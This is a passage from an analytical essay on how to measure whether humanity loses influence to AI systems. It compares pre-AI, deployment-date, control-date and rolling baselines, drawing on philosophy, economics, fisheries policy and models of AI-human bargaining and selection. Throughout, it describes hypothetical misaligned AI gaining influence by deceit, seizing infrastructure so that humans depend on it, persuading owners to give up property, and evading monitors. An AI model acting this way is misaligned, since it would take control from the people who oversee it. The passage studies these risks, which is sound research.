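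The difference can be large. Suppose that, of the first 5 points the misaligned systems gained in the invented example, people knowingly gave them 2 and lost the other 3 through deceit. For Nozick, rectification depends on the best estimate of what would have happened without the injustice. Without the deceit, humans would have held 98 per cent at deployment. If they had then lost the same proportion of their share as they actually did, they would have ended with about 82.5 per cent, so the deceit reduced their final share by 2.5 points. If instead the systems' 2 points had quadrupled, as their 5 points actually did, humans would have ended with 92 per cent, so the deceit reduced their final share by 12 points. Measured from the pre-AI baseline, the loss is 20 points.

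Strategy-stealing itself gives a reason to worry about voluntary transfers. Suppose a few people give the AI side enough to reduce humanity's share of influence from 74 per cent to 66. Everyone else holds what they held before, but in Taylor's worst case humanity's guaranteed share drops from two thirds to half. A follower of Nozick could answer that nobody was entitled to have their neighbours stay rich. That answer is easier to accept for basketball tickets than for gifts that weaken everyone else's position in a contest for the whole future.

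### When circumstances change

In *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992), Jeremy Waldron doubts that anyone can work out what would have happened without an injustice. The answer depends on choices the victims never got to make, such as whether to keep their land, sell it or gamble it away. He mainly argues that changed circumstances can alter what justice requires, even when nobody disputes the history.

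Waldron imagines several groups on a savanna, each with its own water hole. While there is plenty of water, each group may keep the others away from its hole. Then every hole but one dries up, and the group that owns the last one may no longer exclude the rest, although it acquired the hole fairly. Waldron then supposes that, before the drought, a second group forces its way in and starts using the first group's water. This is unjust while the second group has water of its own. Once every hole but the first group's dries up, the second group is entitled to share it, so the drought has superseded the injustice.

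Machine intelligence causes something like this drought in Hanson's economy. Before it arrives, people can live on wages or on income from capital. Afterwards, wages may fall as fast as computer prices do, and people without capital would have little to live on. An unequal distribution of capital that was tolerable while everyone could work might not be tolerable then. Waldron's argument therefore counts against fixing individual shares at their pre-AI level, even if people acquired all of them fairly.

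How the water-hole example bears on humanity's claim against AI systems depends on whether those systems have needs that matter morally. The second group may share the water because its members would otherwise die of thirst. An AI that wants resources only to make paperclips has no comparable claim, and keeping what it took for a long time would not give it one. But Hanson expects the population of machine intelligences to grow very fast and their consumption per head to fall. If they can suffer, a human claim to 100 per cent of everything looks more like the first group refusing to share the last water hole.

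Waldron acknowledges that his view could encourage wrongdoers to keep their gains in the hope that the victims' claim will fade. The danger is greater if the wrongdoer can itself cause the change in circumstances. A misaligned system that seized the power grid and made human life depend on its continued operation should not gain a right to the grid by doing so.

Circumstances also change as new people are born. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a scenario with 100 billion people a thousand years after the singularity, 8 billion of whom were alive before it. If returns are around a thousandfold a year at first, someone who saves half of a $50,000 basic income has $25 million at the start of the second year. After a thousand years of investing, each of those 8 billion would be immensely rich compared with someone living on the basic income alone.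 The largest inequality might then be between generations.

None of the other 92 billion held anything before AI. If the baseline fixes individual shares, theirs are zero, so they could own nothing without falling below the baseline. Under Nozick's theory, they may receive gifts and bequests but have no claim to either. If the baseline instead fixes humanity's total share, whatever they hold counts toward that total, but the total would be no lower if they held nothing.

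Much depends on whether anyone could revise the old claims once settlers had left for other stars. The AI Futures Project's space supplement suggests that every probe sent to colonise another star system should carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to stop the colony from seizing resources that belong to others. The nightwatchman has to travel with the probe because news of a theft might take millions of years to reach anyone who could respond. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), which develops the idea, calls the arrangement a lock-in event and suggests that legitimate authorities should be able to update the nightwatchmen's rules, perhaps after a vote. But an update sent from Earth would take over two million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy. If a colony there suffered Waldron's drought, its nightwatchman would go on protecting the original owners until the update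 arrived, unless the rules it left with made an exception for such cases.

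## A baseline fixed when powerful AI is deployed

The baseline can instead be the share of influence that humans hold when they deploy powerful AI. In the invented example this is 95 per cent, because misaligned systems already have the other 5. The main reason to prefer this date is a forecast that powerful AI will stop shares of influence from drifting. Shares have drifted until now, so a group's share long ago is a poor guide to its share today. If powerful AI ends the drift, the shares people hold then will be the ones that shape the long-run future.

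Christiano made this forecast in 2014, five years before he wrote about strategy-stealing. He presented it as a claim about what is likely, not what would be good. He noted that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had only a small or unpredictable effect on the world today, whereas the distribution shortly after human-level AI arrives might matter for a very long time.

### Why shares have drifted, and why they might stop

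Christiano starts from a model he calls naive, in which whoever controls some resources also controls whatever those resources produce. The model tracks sets of values rather than people, since one person may use resources for several conflicting ends. If everybody reinvested everything, the world would grow richer while each set of values kept the same expected share. Anyone who acquired 1 per cent of the world's resources would have 1 per cent for a very long time.

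Shares do change in this model if some holders spend more than others. Suppose a patient group starts with 5 per cent of all resources and its holdings grow by 10 per cent a year, while everyone else spends a little and their holdings grow by 8 per cent. The patient group has 25 per cent after a century and 93 per cent after three. Its share then levels off, because there is little left for it to gain.

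History has not followed the naive model. Christiano says this is because people are the most important resource and nobody can control the next generation. He gives four reasons why shares have failed to persist, and argues that machine intelligence might remove each one.

People's values change between generations, which was the sixteenth-century noble's problem, and also within their own lifetimes. The owners of machine intelligences, however, could probably decide the machines' values directly. If 1 per cent of the machines had certain values and owned 1 per cent of resources, they could make sure that 1 per cent of new machines had those values too.

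In Christiano's illustration, the owner of 1 per cent of all capital receives only 0.3 per cent of world output, because most income goes to workers as wages. If everyone saves all their income, the owner's wealth grows only 30 per cent as fast as total wealth. When total wealth has doubled, the owner's share has fallen from 1 per cent to 0.62 per cent, and after ten doublings it is below 0.01 per cent. When machines do all the work, someone with 1 per cent of the capital owns about 1 per cent of the machines and receives that share of the income from them, so their share of wealth stays constant.

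Governments redistribute wealth by taxing capital income and sometimes confiscating it. Christiano answers that machine intelligences could argue as persuasively as humans and may well gain political representation in at least some states. If 1 per cent of them have a certain set of values, politics has no particular tendency to reduce the influence of those values. This seems the weakest of his four arguments, since it depends on states giving machines political representation.

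When people die, they have to leave their resources to heirs or managers whose values differ slightly from their own, and the differences build up. A machine could be a successor with exactly the same values, and copies of it could manage the same fortune indefinitely.

Christiano concluded that machine intelligence might lead to a "substantial crystallization of influence", which he found plausible but very far from certain. The drift he describes was among humans, so it never changed humanity's total share. Crystallisation would affect that total, since any share AI systems held by then might also last. Christiano worried that influence could also shift considerably during the transition, perhaps in large part to machines with alien values.

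Because of that worry, the case for deployment as the reference date is incomplete. In the invented example, the share falls from 95 per cent at deployment to 80 per cent at crystallisation, and the 80 per cent share is the one that lasts. Christiano's argument therefore supports using crystallisation as the reference date, but a baseline measured then can never reveal a loss.

Defenders of a deployment baseline need another reason for choosing that date, and the strategy-stealing assumption provides one. The assumption doesn't cover the years before humans have aligned AI, so a baseline fixed at deployment isolates the losses that should not occur if the assumption is true. Crystallisation then explains why those losses would matter so much.

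### Who would own an automated economy

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, reaches a similar conclusion about individual fortunes. Thomas Piketty claimed that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because as capital piled up, each further machine was worth less without extra workers to use it, so returns fell and wages rose. Full automation would remove this correction, because robots stay useful however many there are. Almost everything would then eventually belong to those who were wealthiest at the transition, or to their heirs.

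The starting point would be very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, the United States scores 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality might settle at around 0.95 even if everybody paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction, earned the same return and suffered no shocks. The highest income score recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

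Their forecast holds only if machines can produce every good or a close substitute, capital is plentiful, no government redistributes strongly, and neither wars nor spendthrift heirs break up the large fortunes. Even then, the only winners are the rich people who save the most, invest well, and can bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so.

Investing well here means roughly following the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly make an even-money bet with a 60 per cent chance of winning. The Kelly rule is to stake a fifth of one's wealth each time, which typically makes wealth grow by about 2 per cent a round. Staking half each time typically loses about 3 per cent a round, even though every bet is favourable. Trammell and Patel report that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, then, technicalities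 aside, people who roughly follow the Kelly rule will almost certainly end up with nearly everything.

Initial wealth is therefore not enough to preserve humanity's share. A misaligned system that started with 5 per cent of wealth and followed the rule would in time overtake humans who started with 95 per cent and did not. Humans could keep their share by following the rule too, which would be strategy-stealing applied to investment. Trammell and Patel in effect assume that this works, because they expect everyone with the same budget to get equally good investment advice from AI.

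Redistribution is the condition most open to political choice. Trammell and Patel argue that automation should make it easier while democracy lasts. Governments would no longer have to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. But capital can leave. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, all new investment may go to the other. In that case, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about a decade at an interest rate of 5 per cent, or after a year at 100 per cent. A global tax could still undo crystallisation, but governments would need to coordinate far better than they do now.

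The essay also gives a reason not to measure the baseline by market wealth. About half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans is real estate, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making computers, robots or energy. Two people with equal wealth on the day of deployment could therefore have very different prospects if one owns a house in Kansas City and the other owns part of an AI company. Likewise, if humans had 95 per cent of the world's wealth but held most of it in old housing, their share of influence over the long-run future would be well below 95 per cent.

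### Owning without controlling

Both forecasts assume that people will still control what they own. Property rights work because courts, police and soldiers enforce them. If AI systems take over that work, or could easily defeat whoever does it, human owners may have no way to enforce their claims. An AI much more capable than its owners might also persuade them to sign away their property.

Owners' share can also shrink without theft. Europe's landed aristocracies had most of the capital and much of the political power when the Industrial Revolution began, and industrialists still overtook them. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay makes a similar objection, arguing that rapid technological change creates new forms of capital, and that investors cannot spread their money across all of it when they understand it less well than the AIs do. The commenter expects AIs to end up with the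 capital and the human share to fall to roughly zero.

How quickly this happens depends on how much of the new wealth goes to human owners. Suppose they get 90 per cent of what their capital produces, the rest goes to AI systems that keep everything they earn, and everyone reinvests. The human share then halves over ten doublings of total wealth, which take about 26 years if the economy grows by 30 per cent a year. If human owners get 99 per cent, they still have 93 per cent of their original share after the same ten doublings. Even a small loss matters over a long enough period, but people would have decades to notice it.

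None of this would happen if the AIs were reliably aligned with people who wanted the law to hold. But human titles would then last because the AIs were aligned, so their survival would not be independent evidence that humans will keep their share.

The objection weakens the forecast more than the baseline. If humans can still lose influence after deployment, it makes sense to record what they had at deployment and check later whether they still have it. But the record should track control rather than legal ownership. If humans legally own every data centre, but misaligned systems run a tenth of them and would ignore an order to stop, that tenth should count as the systems' influence from the start.

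### Which event counts as deployment

"Deployment" could refer to at least four events: a developer's staff start using a new model, they start using it to build its successor, a few selected customers get access, or everyone does. These events may be months apart, and some may never happen.

In November 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, separated internal use of its new models from their general release. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company will wait 14 days before it uses any new advanced model to help build later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic could therefore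 use a new model to help build its successor after two weeks, while the public waits indefinitely. If deployment means general release, Anthropic would not have deployed that model.

Policy proposals also use more than one of these events. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has long supported mandatory risk assessments for commercially released models, which makes release the relevant event. He also wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successors. These limits concern what a company does with a model before release.

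General release is too late a date for the baseline. A misaligned model that helps build its successor might pass on its own goals, and the developer might come to depend on both models before anyone outside had used either. Suppose in the invented example misaligned systems have 2 per cent of influence when they first do AI research and 5 per cent at general release. The shortfall at crystallisation is 18 points if measured from the first AI research, but only 15 if measured from general release, which leaves out the 3 points that humans lost inside the laboratory.

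The use of AI in AI research has no obvious first day, though. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a gradual change. From 2023 to 2025, staff copied short pieces of code from chatbots. Then came agents that could write whole files, and current agents can run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The company's engineers now ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reports that by September 2026, Anthropic was describing Claude as a significant help in developing its successor. Any of these stages could reasonably be called the start of AI research by AI.

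A waiting period before a new model starts work does not give a precise baseline date either. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. AI of roughly the new model's ability is therefore already at work before the new model officially starts.

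Powerful AI could instead count as deployed once any developer lets a model build its successor without human direction. This capability-based definition ignores product launches and covers every company. BNN Bloomberg reports Amodei as saying that no model could do this in November 2026, but that one might be able to soon. However, the event would happen in private, and the developer would decide when to allow it. A company whose influence was growing quickly would benefit from a later baseline, which would include more of its gains. Outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, which Amodei has proposed, could at least record when the event happened.

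### Racing towards a known date

If the reference date is still in the future, people have time to prepare for it. Trammell and Patel write that readers who care about their place in the future distribution, but are not yet among the world's richest, should accumulate capital as early as they can, get into private AI firms and take unusually large risks. They say these readers will probably go bust but have no other hope of catching up.

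In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, modelled what happens if everybody thinks this way. The model economy has many identical households that do not know when transformative AI will arrive. Each year they decide how much to spend and how much to save. They can put savings into capital, such as machines, or into bonds, which are loans to one another.

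When transformative AI arrives, two things happen at once. Productivity growth jumps from 1.8 per cent a year to 30, and AI takes over all human work. The total amount of labour stays the same, but the wages now go to whoever controls the AI. A household's allotment of AI labour depends on its capital at the moment of arrival:

allotment = (*k*/*K*)^λ ÷ the average of (*k*/*K*)^λ over all households

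Here *k* is the household's capital, *K* is the average, and λ (lambda) sets how much wealth matters. If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount of AI labour. If λ is 1, a household with 10 per cent more capital gets 10 per cent more AI labour. It gets 21 per cent more if λ is 2 and 46 per cent more if λ is 4. Maresca does not model how the rich would secure their larger allotments, which might be through markets or politics.

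This rule gives capital a second use. Besides its ordinary return, an extra unit of capital brings a strategic premium:

premium = *p* × (λ/*k*) × *V*

The first term, *p*, is the probability that transformative AI arrives next year. The second is the extra AI labour that one more unit of capital would secure, and *V* is the present value to the household of the wages from a unit of AI labour. Bonds bring no such premium, so a household will lend only if the interest rate makes up for the AI labour it might have gained by holding capital instead.

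Maresca used two sets of arrival probabilities, one from Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, and one from the forecasting website Metaculus, whose users expected an earlier arrival. The table gives the resulting first-year interest rates on one-year and thirty-year loans.

| λ | Cotra, 1 year | Cotra, 30 years | Metaculus, 1 year | Metaculus, 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
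| 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 12.88% | 17.70% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Raising λ from 0, where wealth doesn't matter, to 1 more than triples the one-year rate, but raising it further adds little. Savings respond even more strongly. Households begin by saving about 80 per cent of output when λ is 1, whereas they run down their capital for the first five to twelve years when λ is 0 because they expect to be much richer later. Maresca considers the 80 per cent figure extreme and thinks real households would react less.

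The households are identical, so they all save more by the same amount and their allotments stay the same. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. The households would be better off if they could agree to save less.

The model's simplifications limit what it can show about the choice of a reference date. Its households start equal, so it cannot show who would win a race between unequal ones. It also fixes the amount of AI labour and takes the arrival date as given. Maresca acknowledges that investment probably affects the pace of AI development. If extra savings paid for data centres, the race would bring the arrival date closer. Everyone in the model is human, so humanity's total share is 100 per cent throughout.

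Outside the model, a race could easily reduce that total. An AI developer that expects to keep whatever share it has at deployment gains by moving quickly beforehand, and testing slows it down. If it skips tests that would have revealed a misaligned system, it may increase its own share while humanity's total share shrinks.

In Maresca's model, households race because their wealth when AI arrives determines what they get. If that date were used only to judge afterwards whether humanity had lost influence, nobody would have a reason to race. The choice of baseline changes behaviour only if it determines who gets what, or if people expect it to.

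### Control dates

Fishery managers in the United States face a similar problem. When they plan to limit access to a fishery, they often decide who qualifies by looking at how much each boat has caught. News of the plan therefore gives people a reason to buy boats and catch as much as they can, which is bad for a stock that may already need protection.

Their remedy is the control date. The Pacific Council (2024), which helps manage fisheries off the west coast, says it may recommend disregarding any fishing after that date when deciding who qualifies. The date can already be past when the public learns of it. The National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) notice *Control Date for Qualifying Landings History in the Western Gulf of Alaska* (2013) appeared on 21 March and gave 1 March as the date, so anyone who started fishing in response was too late. NMFS's *Control date* of 5 November 1999,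 for part of the Pacific groundfish fishery, was meant to discourage both new boats and extra fishing by existing ones "based on economic speculation".

A control date is only a warning. *All Control Dates* (2011), from NOAA Fisheries (also called the National Marine Fisheries Service), states that a control date does not commit a council to any particular plan and that the council may rescind it. Boats that fished before the date are not guaranteed a place. Some control dates lead to no action. A 2016 NOAA Fisheries list includes a September 1996 control date for ocean pout, a bottom-dwelling fish, with no action under way twenty years later.

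In Maresca's model, a control date that everyone believed in would end the race. If a government announced that it would allot AI labour according to each household's capital on some past date, further saving could not change anyone's allotment. The strategic premium would disappear, and the one-year interest rate would be about 3 per cent, as it is when λ is 0.

A date that people only half believed in would do little to slow the race. If households saw an even chance that the government would drop the rule and go by wealth at arrival, the premium would halve, which has the same effect as halving λ. With λ at 2, the one-year rate would fall from 10.50 to 9.85 per cent on Cotra's forecast, and from 17.70 to 16.34 per cent on Metaculus's. A warning as loose as those in the fisheries might keep a few speculators from buying boats, but households competing for a permanent share of all future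 wages would need a much firmer one.

Such a rule would also need somebody to enforce it. A fishery council can ignore recent catches because quotas do not exist until the authorities create them, but no authority issues influence over the long-run future. If Christiano is right about crystallisation, shares last because their holders can use them to produce more, regardless of any announced date. To restore the shares of an earlier date, a government would have to take back what people had gained since then, and shares crystallise only if there is little such redistribution.

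A control date is more promising for things that a public authority has not yet handed out, such as the tickets to parts of space in *AI 2040*. The authority could announce that people may buy extra tickets only with wealth they held before a date already past. It would need good records of that wealth, just as fishers need proof of their catches, but the value of a stake in a private AI company is much harder to establish than the weight of a catch. Misaligned systems would be harder to deter than investors, because a system that expects no legal share under any rule loses nothing by seizing what it can after the date.

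A control date that worked would also replace the deployment baseline it was supposed to protect. If an authority divides the future according to what everyone held before the race began, the reference date becomes the control date instead of the deployment date. In the invented example, a control date before transformative AI would restore humanity's baseline to 100 per cent. If the authority chose the day misaligned systems first did AI research, the baseline would be 98 per cent, and a rule that treated all holders alike would leave those systems with the other 2 per cent.

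## A baseline that is updated continuously

A fixed baseline needs a date, and people who stand to gain or lose will argue over which one. A rolling baseline avoids this argument by comparing each share only with the share just before it. With monthly steps, for example, the baseline at step *t* is the share humans held at step *t* − 1, and the rule is that they should expect to keep it. Their share at step *t*, *h*(*t*), then becomes the new baseline, however it came about.

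With a continuously updated baseline, nobody has to find out who held what in 1990 or decide which of several events counted as deployment. The rule also matches Christiano's statement of the strategy-stealing assumption, which compares a misaligned AI with a human group that is about as large at the time. Since the rule applies the fair-bet condition to a single month, a long run of losses is evidence that the assumption is failing. The month in which the run began is a clue to the cause, whereas a comparison with 1990 gives only the total change.

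A rolling baseline also preserves transfers that people chose, including when they willingly delegate decisions to an AI. If a woman knowingly leaves her estate to an AI, a month later the AI's holding is as secure as anybody else's. But the same is true if the AI tricked her into signing, because by then the baseline includes the proceeds of the fraud.

### Losses too small to notice

If humans met the rule exactly every month, their expected share would never fall. In practice, anyone who applies it must tolerate small falls, because even a fair contest produces some bad months. Suppose humans start with all the influence, the tolerance is 2 per cent of their remaining share, and they lose that much every month. They have 78 per cent after a year and 48 per cent after three. In the 35th month they drop below half, and Taylor's theorem no longer guarantees them anything. They lose about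 1 percentage point that month, half as much as in the first.

Slower losses eventually have the same effect. A loss of 0.5% a month halves the share in 11.5 years, and a loss of 0.1% a month halves it in 58 years.

The interval between updates matters as much as the tolerance. A tolerance of 2 per cent a month allows humanity's share to fall by more than a fifth in a year, while 2 per cent a year allows a fall of only 2 per cent. A rolling baseline therefore replaces the choice of a date with the choice of an interval, and anyone who gained from humanity's losses would prefer a short one.

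Measurement error makes small losses even harder to detect. Suppose each monthly estimate of humanity's share has a typical error of 3 points. The difference between two successive estimates then has a typical error of about 4 points, so a real fall of 2 points is too small to distinguish from error. A comparison across all three years has the same typical error, but the total fall of 52 points is much larger than that error.

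The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described a similar problem in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the stocks at the start of its careers as normal and measures later changes against them. Stocks have shrunk by the time the next generation starts work, so its baseline is lower. People get used to the slow disappearance of species and set recovery targets too low. Pauly wanted scientists to treat old anecdotes as data. For example, a colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s, had complained about bluefin tuna getting tangled in his nets. The tuna had disappeared from those waters by the time Pauly wrote.

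A rolling baseline shifts by design, unlike the one Pauly's scientists shifted by accident. Three years is also much shorter than a career, so most people would remember having had more influence. They might still have little idea how much more, because nobody measures humanity's share of influence the way biologists measure a catch.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a slide of this kind could happen without any AI seizing power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without people. Labour receives about 60 per cent of American national output, and consumers, who get most of their money from work, account for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers,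 soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Cultures also depend on people, since an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them.

If AI does the work, much of this protection disappears. Rentier states give some idea of the result. Their governments get their revenue from oil instead of taxes, so they depend less on their citizens and answer to them less.

Humans can lose influence to AIs without anyone intending it. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a country that holds back risks falling behind its rivals. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi expects people to keep voluntarily giving AIs more power even if developers succeed in aligning each AI with its user. A rolling baseline would let this process run to completion, because it includes every voluntary transfer after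 a month.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between the economy, culture and the state work just as well against people as for them, so people can't rely on the state to protect them from the economy, or on culture to protect them from the state. Companies, for example, can spend their AI profits on lobbying. If a government replaces lost wages with welfare payments, its citizens become dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

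If each loss makes later losses larger in this way, the monthly rate of loss will rise rather than stay at 2 per cent. Suppose AI systems start with 5 per cent of influence, and each month humans lose a fraction of their share equal to a tenth of the AI share. The first monthly loss is only half a per cent. Losses first exceed 2 per cent in the 18th month, by which time humans have 79 per cent of influence, and humans drop below half 13 months after that. An alarm set at 2 per cent would go off only after the AI systems had more than four times their original share.

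People might get richer even as their share of influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment; in absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land or energy. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, where "baseline" means the default outcome, describes an extreme version in which AIs that care slightly about human welfare let humanity live comfortably on a tiny fraction of the roughly 4 billion reachable galaxies. A rolling comparison made after that point would show no loss.

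To detect disempowerment early, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much of popular culture still comes mainly from people. They concede that this is difficult, partly because many of the systems being measured offer no external reference point. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* also warns that a society whose "epistemic floor" has already dropped might be unable to recognise misalignment. Both problems are reasons to record these measures now and keep the early figures, which a rolling baseline would discard.

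### Would the losses continue?

Many critics doubt that the losses would reach everyone. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter asks how shareholders would lose their purchasing power if AI-run companies kept paying them the profits, and expects power to concentrate among a few humans instead. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds little argument that disempowerment would extend to all humans without misalignment.

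If these critics are right, no baseline for the species as a whole would show the change. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* accepts an extreme version of this, writing that humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled if a billionaire with obedient AIs took over the Earth and killed almost everyone who disagreed with him.

Other critics think aligned AI would let people stop their gradual loss of influence, because anyone could ask an AI what was about to go wrong and what to do about it. The best reply comes from a commenter in the *Gradual Disempowerment* discussion, who finds this argument tempting but notes that people may prefer not to disrupt things or question their beliefs. An AI that goes along with those preferences is still, in a sense, aligned with them.

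Another commenter there borrows Christiano's treatment of saving to argue that people who ignore AI advice lose influence once, while those who listen keep theirs. If only 1 per cent listen, human control over the future might fall a hundredfold, but not to zero. A rolling baseline is fairly harmless if losses come only once, but it fails if each new generation of AI brings another "one-time" loss. The two sides disagree largely about which to expect.

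*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) separately argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that speeds up the decline but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as workers' resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI in 2023. Professionals displaced by AI may be better able to organise than the textile workers were. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to go different ways, which makes a uniform worldwide loss less likely. But Jedlička grants that the direct impact of the early revolts was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues think a state with advanced AI might shut down unrest before it had any effect.

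The choice of baseline also has practical consequences because people may resist losing influence. Jedlička stresses that people respond more to their interpretation of events than to the events themselves. People who compare this month with last month see a loss of 2 per cent and may well put up with it, while those who remember an earlier figure see that they have lost half. The baseline the public uses could therefore affect how much more influence it loses.

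### Bargaining with an AI that needs humans less

Two papers from November 2026 use mathematical models to study whether humans can hold their position. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models humans and AI dividing one unit of resources, with a fraction *x* going to humans. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. Mohseni tests whether humans end up better off than they were before AI, when they had all the resources. This baseline is fixed at the pre-AI level, but it measures welfare rather than share.

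Mohseni models human welfare as 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *x* is the human share of resources and *s* is the productivity of resources in human hands, which equals 1 before AI. Humans are as well off as before when *sx* = 1. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, humans can therefore lose 90 per cent of their share and be no worse off.

An AI that cares nothing for humans will compensate them only for what they contribute, which is at most a fraction 1 − θ of the resources. In the case just described, exchange can keep humans above their old standard of living only while θ is below 0.9 (assuming that human labour and institutions can run on a tenth of the resources or less). Even then, an AI in a strong bargaining position can push them lower. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, and the AI may be able to make that outcome worse for humans. Humans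 could accept a series of agreements, each better than no agreement, and still end up worse off than if they had never met the AI.

Mohseni proves that, other things equal, the agreed human share never rises when the AI becomes more independent, gains bargaining power, or can make a breakdown costlier for humans. Once θ reaches 1, and if humans cannot impose costs on the AI, they stay above the baseline only if it cares about them. The weight it puts on human welfare, on a scale from 0 to 1, must be at least

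κ*x*ₕ / (κ*x*ₕ + *b*)

Here κ (kappa) is the AI's output per unit of resources, *b* is the pre-AI level of welfare, about 0.63, and *x*ₕ is the share that restores it. If *x*ₕ is 0.1, the minimum weight is 0.61 when κ is 10, 0.94 when κ is 100 and 0.99 when κ is 1,000. The exact figures depend on the units chosen. The rise towards 1 depends on the assumption that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that it values extra resources more and more, relative to humans, as it becomes more capable.

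Caring AIs may also lose out to less caring ones. In the model, AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep, so a variant that keeps everything will spread unless its expected punishment is at least the share that aligned variants leave to humans. If that share is a tenth and monitors catch half of all misaligned variants, the penalty must take at least a fifth of each caught variant's resources. This result assumes that whatever humans receive adds nothing to growth. If humans followed strategy-stealing and reinvested their share through AI of their own, they and their AI together could grow as fast as the misaligned variant.

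### Selection among AI systems

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) replaces bargaining with natural selection. AI systems multiply as people deploy them, and behaviour that helps them multiply becomes more common. A system can either spend part of its resources serving humans, which is the aligned action, or spend them all on replicating.

Alignment can still benefit AI systems as insurance. Occasionally every system in a family fails at once, and humans prefer to restore systems that have served them. Suppose such a failure has a 2 per cent chance in each AI generation, serving humans takes 10 per cent of a system's resources, and humans can always tell aligned behaviour from unaligned behaviour. If AI systems cannot recover without human help, selection favours taking the aligned action a fifth of the time. That fraction falls to zero once the systems'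 own capacity to recover reaches about 20 per cent of the capacity that humans provide.

Partial alignment may not be enough to sustain the human population. In the model, aligned AI activity helps the human population grow and self-directed AI activity harms it. When AI can outgrow humans without their help, both populations grow without limit if alignment is above a critical level, but the human population shrinks towards zero if alignment is below it.

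The better outcome does not guarantee humans a constant share. Lo and Zhao count people and AI systems, not influence, and the human population can grow while shrinking as a fraction of the total. If it grew tenfold every time the number of AI systems grew a thousandfold, both populations would grow without limit while the human fraction went to zero.

Their model also includes a case similar to the 2 per cent example, in which humans establish alignment by controlling which systems may replicate, but that control then ends and humans help all systems alike. If full alignment reduces replication by 5 per cent per AI generation, and there are 50 AI generations to each human generation, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 8 per cent of its former value within one human generation.

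Luck also affects the outcome. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 histories with the same starting conditions and different random failures. In 52 per cent of the histories, humans won the race to sufficient alignment within ten human generations.

Mohseni assumes that AI will become independent of humans, and Lo and Zhao work out what follows if it does, but neither paper proves that it will. In both models, humans own no AI that competes for influence on their behalf. The results therefore show how a human share can erode when people can't use strategy-stealing, and are weaker evidence about a world where they can.

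### A cap on the total loss

An obvious repair is to keep the monthly comparison and add a limit on the cumulative loss, but this brings back a fixed baseline and the argument about its date, because cumulative loss has to be measured from some starting day. For example, if the limit is 10 per cent and humans lose 2 per cent of their remaining share each month, they exceed the limit in the sixth month, when they still have 89 per cent of the share they held on the starting day.

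A limit on losses over a moving window needs no fixed reference date, but it only slows the decline. If humans may lose up to 10 per cent of their share in any twelve months, they can be down to 48 per cent of their original share after seven years.

Another option is to measure from the highest share that humans have ever held. Nobody has to choose that date, but humanity as a whole held 100 per cent before any AI had influence of its own, so this is the same as the pre-AI baseline. An absolute floor, such as two thirds of all influence, also has no explicit date. In practice it allows a total loss of one third from the same 100 per cent, although its defenders could justify it by what two thirds would secure rather than by what humans once had.

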